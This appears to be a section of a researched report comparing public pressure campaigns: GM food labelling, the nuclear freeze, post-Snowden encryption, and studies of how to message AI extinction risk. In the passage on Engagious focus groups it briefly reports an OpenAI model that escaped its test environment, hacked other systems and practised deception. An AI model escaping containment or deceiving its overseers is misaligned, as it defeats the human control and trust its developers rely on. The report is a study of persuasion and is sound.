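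The campaign had lost four statewide votes, but it changed packaging across the United States. The link between the campaign and this change is better documented than most because the companies mentioned Vermont in their announcements. Researchers could also study what people did once the labels appeared.

Many opponents of labelling had expected a label to work as a warning. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the law. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. They suggest that a label gives people a feeling of control, which is similar to Grierson's explanation for why his paste succeeded. The true effect could be larger, because some companies labelled their products nationally and the comparison group therefore saw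 labels too. It could also be smaller, because Vermont had just had a long argument about the subject, and opposition might have dropped anyway once the campaigners had won and gone quiet.

Purchase records are better evidence about behaviour. *GMO and Non-GMO Labeling Effects* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2023) used supermarket scanner data and found that the compulsory GM labels had no detectable effect on demand for the products that carried them. Demand for products voluntarily labelled "non-GMO" had already been growing. The researchers attributed 36% of the new uptake of those products to awareness raised by state labelling debates, including debates in states that never passed a law.

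These results fit the pressure view better than the British results do. The campaign changed packaging for everybody, but only a minority of shoppers moved to non-GMO brands. Most people kept buying what they had bought before, so companies that feared a label would ruin their sales were wrong, at least in the United States.

### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign's one-sentence demand was that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people, less than half of 1% of the US population, rallied in New York in June 1982, and that autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Polls found that 70% or more of Americans supported it, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia entry that makes much the same case as Lawrence Wittner's history.

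In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes. It passed one in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, after the Democrats had gained 26 seats in the November elections. The order of events suggests that the campaign changed some members' votes and the election brought in other supporters. But the resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected its own version. Later in May the House also voted to go ahead with the MX, a new nuclear missile, with the help of members who had just voted for the freeze and found it much easier to support a popular resolution than to cancel a missile.

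It is harder to tell whether the movement changed President Reagan's policy. He took office as a critic of earlier arms agreements, but in December 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated an entire class of nuclear missiles, 2,692 in all.

Wittner argues that public pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Robert McFarlane, who helped organise the White House's response to the freeze campaign and later became national security adviser, told Wittner in an interview that the administration saw the campaign as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. His testimony is useful because he had no obvious reason to flatter the protesters, though he was recalling events from years before.

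In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf finds that protest can lead American governments to enter arms talks by creating electoral pressure, helping sympathetic members of Congress, and strengthening officials who already want to negotiate. The timing of the 1982 talks on long-range weapons fits his argument well. Reagan proposed them in May, and they began at the end of June, the month of the New York rally.

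Other historians give the credit elsewhere:

- Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had sincerely wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons since long before the freeze.
- Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), thinks he became more conciliatory because a series of frights in late 1983, including Soviet alarm at a NATO exercise, convinced him that war could start by accident.
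- Many accounts give the main role to Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 and accepted terms his predecessors had refused.
- Supporters of Reagan's arms build-up say that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only because NATO had put new ones in Europe, which a freeze would have prevented.

None of these explanations fits all the dates. Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984, before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't explain the change of tone. Fear of accidental war can't explain the talks of 1982. By 1987 the freeze movement had faded, and Reagan had won 49 of 50 states against an opponent who supported the freeze, so fear of the voters is a poor explanation for the treaty.

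The earlier protests could still have shaped the outcome in one way. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to the encyclopedia entry, he made such proposals to undercut the protesters, and the Soviet government later startled American officials by accepting them. If so, protest helped to produce an offer that the Reagan administration may not have expected to honour. But Reagan made that offer before the American freeze campaign peaked, and aimed it mainly at protesters in Western Europe.

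There is fairly good evidence that the freeze campaign affected when the administration agreed to talk and how Reagan spoke in public, but much less that it affected the terms of the treaty. In March 1983 Reagan used the same fear to promote a missile shield, a proposal that, according to Boyer, undercut the campaign. The shield offered worried people another simple remedy, but this one did not require them to trust the Soviet Union.

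### Encryption and surveillance law after Snowden

Companies did far more than individuals to encrypt communications after Edward Snowden's leaks. About 18 months after the first disclosures, only 2% of American adults had taken up email encryption. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA was secretly copying data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's own data centres. Google sped up encryption work it had already begun, Yahoo promised the next month to encrypt those links, and Microsoft announced similar plans in December. Brad Smith, Microsoft's chief lawyer, put government snooping in the same category as attacks by sophisticated hackers. In September 2014 Apple released iPhone software that encrypted locked phones so that Apple itself could not open them. By April 2016 WhatsApp had given more than a billion people encryption that let only the sender and recipient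 read a message, and most of them didn't have to change a setting.

Companies announced specific changes within weeks of specific news stories about surveillance, and named surveillance as the reason. Their motives were partly commercial, because foreign governments and businesses were threatening to buy elsewhere. Losing a few of these large customers could hurt a company more than annoying millions of users who stayed. Criminal hackers had also given companies reason to encrypt, and Google had made encrypted connections the default for Gmail in 2010, soon after it disclosed an attack from China. The surveillance disclosures probably sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

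Campaigns explain less of the later growth in web encryption. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. By then, website owners could get the necessary certificates for free, and browsers were warning visitors about unencrypted sites.

The companies were also selective, and gave up nothing that their advertising businesses depended on. Encrypting the links between data centres made it harder for the NSA to tap cables in secret, but Google and Yahoo could still read their users' email and had to hand it over when they received a valid order.

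The main legal result was the USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on 2 June 2015. It stopped the NSA from collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. The agency could still ask phone companies for records, but only by using a specific search term, such as a phone number.

The first Snowden story revealed the bulk collection in June 2013. Seven weeks later, a proposal to cut off its funding failed in the House by only 12 votes. A federal privacy board reported in January 2014 that it could not find a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, but a reform bill still failed in the Senate that November. By the following summer, an appeals court had ruled the programme unlawful and the section of law behind it was about to expire, so members of Congress who wanted to keep some version of the programme had to pass a bill.

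The disclosures probably stopped Congress from renewing that section as it had before, and the deadline and the ruling may have brought its debate to an end. Privacy campaigners and technology companies lobbied for the bill, but it is hard to say how much difference they made. The law did not change PRISM, although foreign customers had been much more upset about that programme than about the collection of American phone records. Congress renewed the powers behind it in 2018 and 2024.

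### When pressure and opinion differ

A company that judges public opinion by phone calls and front pages learns what the angriest people think, and may treat them as typical. Most of Tesco's customers wanted a choice, but the supermarkets stocked almost no GM food. People who had liked the cheaper GM tomato paste could no longer buy it, and they had little reason to organise because each had lost only a few pence.

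Public pressure can also change what companies do when there is little evidence of risk. In May 1999, three weeks after Tesco's decision, ministers told the House of Lords that the government's chief medical officer and chief scientific adviser saw no current evidence that genetic modification made food inherently harmful. They also said that the Royal Society had dismissed the potato research (Hansard, 1999). Supermarkets did not claim to have found a danger. They only had to consider whether some customers were worried, because a shop can lose as much trade over a mistaken worry as over a justified one.

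The nuclear freeze campaign had majority support, so it can't be criticised for lacking it, although opponents thought a freeze would make war more likely. Encryption is a mixed case. In February 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. A Pew survey found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should help and 38% thought it should not.

Institutions should not simply follow the majority. Days after the first Snowden story, 56% of Americans told Pew that it was acceptable for the NSA to track phone records to investigate terrorism, but the minority who objected turned out to have the better legal case. Strength of feeling arguably matters too, so a customer who strongly objects to a food may deserve more attention than three who hardly care.

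Such decisions can be easy to reverse if the public has lost interest. British supermarkets had also promised not to sell poultry or pork from animals raised on GM feed. Asda dropped the promise for poultry and eggs in 2010, and by 2013 every big chain except Waitrose had abandoned it. Campaigners protested, but shoppers did not noticeably react, according to The Conversation's article. GM soya oil had been on sale all along, and its distributors said that compulsory labels, introduced in 2004, had not affected sales.

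## Warnings about artificial intelligence: near harms or extinction

A fairly small number of angry customers got genetically modified soya out of British supermarkets, and many people who warn about AI hope that public pressure will also influence AI companies and governments. They disagree about whether to lead with the warning that AI could kill everyone or with lost jobs and harm to children, which people can picture more easily. Both sides can now cite studies, but most of these record only what people said just after reading or hearing something.

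### Three short warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement worked much like a consensus message, because it told readers who was worried but not why, and it didn't suggest anything they could do.

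The second warning is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a critical article, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reduces the book's long explanation to three steps: AI starts to improve itself very quickly, then it becomes superintelligent (far more capable than people), and finally its goals turn out to be deadly to humans.

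In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This statement did include a remedy, but only governments could carry it out, as with the atomic scientists' plan for international control.

### The case for jobs and children

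In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings get attention but do not lead to action. They say this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and have no experience they can connect to an AI takeover.

To find out what would work better, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction came last overall, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

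This method ranks messages well, but it can't show that any of them would make a person act, because one message would rank first even if all 18 were useless. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One odd line about a chatbot therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about average. Extinction might also have scored higher with three different messages.

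Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, so they had an interest in finding a message that works. They had less obvious reason to want warnings about extinction to do worse. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and the result is more believable because it goes against their own experience.

Their psychological explanation, that reminders of death make people dismiss a message, is less well supported. If it were right, frightening messages should often backfire, but the large pooled analysis of fear appeals found no circumstances in which they did. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves report a weakness in the recommendation to talk about jobs. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

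### An hour at Harvard

Soares and his allies could reply that one sentence in a list does not test their case, which takes longer to make. Soares presented that case at a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physics lecturer Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared attendees' anonymous answers from before and after the event.

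The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

That figure makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could move only in jumps. The median answer went from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose by 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

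| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is what one would expect if the argument itself caused the changes, because newcomers had the most to learn from it. But the top and bottom rows contain 25 people in total, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

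The audience was also unusual. Before Soares began, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title are probably easier to persuade than people who don't. There was no control group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. Some attendees may have given a higher number after the talk to be polite.

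About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, perhaps because they had left unimpressed. If none of those 40 had changed their minds, the share who moved up would drop from 33% to 22%. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares discuss most of the other faults, but a repeat by someone with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence.

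The two studies conflict less than the people who cite them, because they measured different things. The October test measured which sentence appeals most to people who have not been thinking about AI. The Harvard survey measured how an hour of argument affected people who had come to hear it. An argument that persuades most newcomers who hear all of it can still be a poor way to start a campaign, because very few people will sit through it.

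### Arguments on paper

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a rougher but more revealing test. Over four rounds, the group asked roughly 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity. Each person then read one of 11 arguments and answered again.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the main round, 500 people saw the arguments without counterarguments. Of these, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3%. So the effect of an argument depended heavily on whether people also saw counterarguments. At Harvard, people heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them.

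AI Impacts included a dummy argument in its survey, presenting AI's potential to contribute a lot to making music as a reason to fear for humanity. People found it the third most compelling argument. The argument from expert opinion, which is more or less what the 2023 statement relies on, did worst at raising estimates of the risk. Its wording may explain this. The text gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, while the average reader had started at 24%, so some may have moved towards the experts' figure. AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy", which is fair, since many of the answers look like noise.

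A campaigner's pilot study shows how much the choice of question matters. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk and asked whether reading it had affected their concern. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned, which he takes as proof that opinion is easy to shift. But a fifth of his sample were friends and family, and he had no control group because everyone read a warning. He also asked people to report their own change of mind, which Graham and Coppock showed people do badly. AI Impacts instead asked for an estimate before and after, and found that most people's estimates didn't change.

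### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think extinction warnings do harm even when they persuade people. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the researcher Tim van Erven calls doomsday talk a "smokescreen" that hides duller but more urgent problems.

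Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three experiments, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. This is the best designed of the studies of extinction warnings described here, because it had random assignment, a control group and predictions registered in advance.

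The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as more capable of causing those harms. In the second, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result was borderline and disappeared in the larger third experiment.

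People thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. This is consistent with the October 2025 message test.

People can worry about both extinction and present harms more easily than newspapers can give both prominent coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against warnings of extinction distracting individuals from present harms, but points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. On that question, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that interest in present harms has held up or even grown alongside talk of extinction. Interest in both may have grown because AI was in the news, so this doesn't show how much attention present harms would have had without the talk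 of extinction.

### Starting with the present

If extinction warnings don't push out other worries, a campaign could use both. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that a speaker begin with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discuss a recent incident, then future catastrophes, and finish with specific laws. Engagious, a research company, tested scripts on groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026.

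The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect".

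That order of topics probably did help, but the evidence is thin because the company rewrote other parts of the script at the same time, gives no participant numbers, and apparently never tried a different order. The July finding may be more useful. People supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds outside a focus group, campaigners for those policies may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

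### Opinion in late 2026

Most Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

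The timing does not fit well with the campaigns having caused this. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the 2024 figure.

| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
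| June 2025 | 43% |

The extinction statement came out between the first two surveys, and YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern afterwards. YouGov (2025) recorded the rise to 43% before the book or the superintelligence statement appeared. In Britain, however, YouGov (2023) found that the share of people who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% just after the 2023 statement, but ChatGPT was also released during those 15 months.

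Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't belong in this table. The poll's wording was that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to worry about than the end of the human race.

YouGov's later figures suggest that the recent rise in concern is mostly among liberals. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Campaigns that affected the public generally would be unlikely to produce this difference. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, so people may be following their party's leaders, as Swedes did on nuclear power. As recently as October 2025, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between the parties in how risky people thought AI was for society.

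People had many other reasons to worry by then. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentions that company leaders were calling for a slowdown and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. The products had also become far more capable, and families had blamed chatbots for teenagers' suicides. The whole country was exposed to all of this at once, so there is no comparison group. Campaigners may have shaped how people understood these events, but the polls can't show whether they did.

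### What people have done about it

The best evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment about AI and jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three versions of a speech by an imaginary politician, which warned of lost jobs and worse conditions, promised growth, or gave a balanced view. A control group read no speech. People could then choose a petition to support and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to Change.org to sign it.

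The warning raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced speeches made people slightly less willing to sign.

Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign the petition and about 3% did, even though they had the link in front of them. Some people may not have wanted to visit another website or put their names on a public petition, but a real campaign has the same problems. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so the warning's effect on signing is unknown. Two months later they questioned 2,991 participants again and found that the speeches no longer made any difference to the policies people wanted.

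These results complicate the case for warning about jobs instead of extinction. The message about jobs was the most compelling in the October 2025 comparison, but here a warning about jobs changed what people asked of politicians, but not what they were prepared to do. Nobody has tested an extinction warning in the same way, so it might do better or worse.

Trippenbach and colleagues also report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement and the international summit that followed it, then rose in late August 2025 with news of the suicides. Searching is a much weaker sign of action than calling a legislator, but the rise suggests that one family's story led more people to look for information than a statement signed by several hundred experts did.

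No comparable study seems to have counted the calls, donations or votes that an AI warning produced. People also use AI despite worrying about it. In June 2025 about a third of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, and 27% of those users expected AI's effect on society to be negative. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

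### Lessons from the bomb

Wilson wants a mass movement for AI safety and takes nuclear disarmament as his model. He argues that protest turned an abstract danger into a crisis, and that governments signed the treaties of 1963 and 1987 because people demanded action. The history does not support so strong a claim, at least for 1987, because the American freeze campaign had already faded by then. Wilson also picks movements that were followed by success, which the atomic scientists' campaign of 1946 was not.

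Trippenbach and colleagues use the same history to argue the opposite. They count the 1983 film *The Day After* as a success but say an AI version would fail, because viewers in 1983 knew what Hiroshima had looked like and many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. But the studies of the film found no change in viewers' opinions on nuclear policy. Their doubts about extinction warnings look stronger if even a film whose viewers knew about Hiroshima achieved so little, but the same finding suggests that the film had little success to explain.

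The danger of AI is also more disputed than that of nuclear weapons. Nobody in 1946 doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, while AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome a median chance of 5% and a mean of 16%. AI also has household uses, which nuclear weapons did not. A country may not trust its rival to stop, which is almost the same difficulty that campaigners against nuclear weapons faced. Some of the conservative men in Engagious's groups worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

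The British campaign against GM food looks like a more practical model in one respect, because it had to persuade only a handful of companies. However, an AI company that agreed to stop would give up the product it exists to sell, while supermarkets lost almost nothing by changing their soya.
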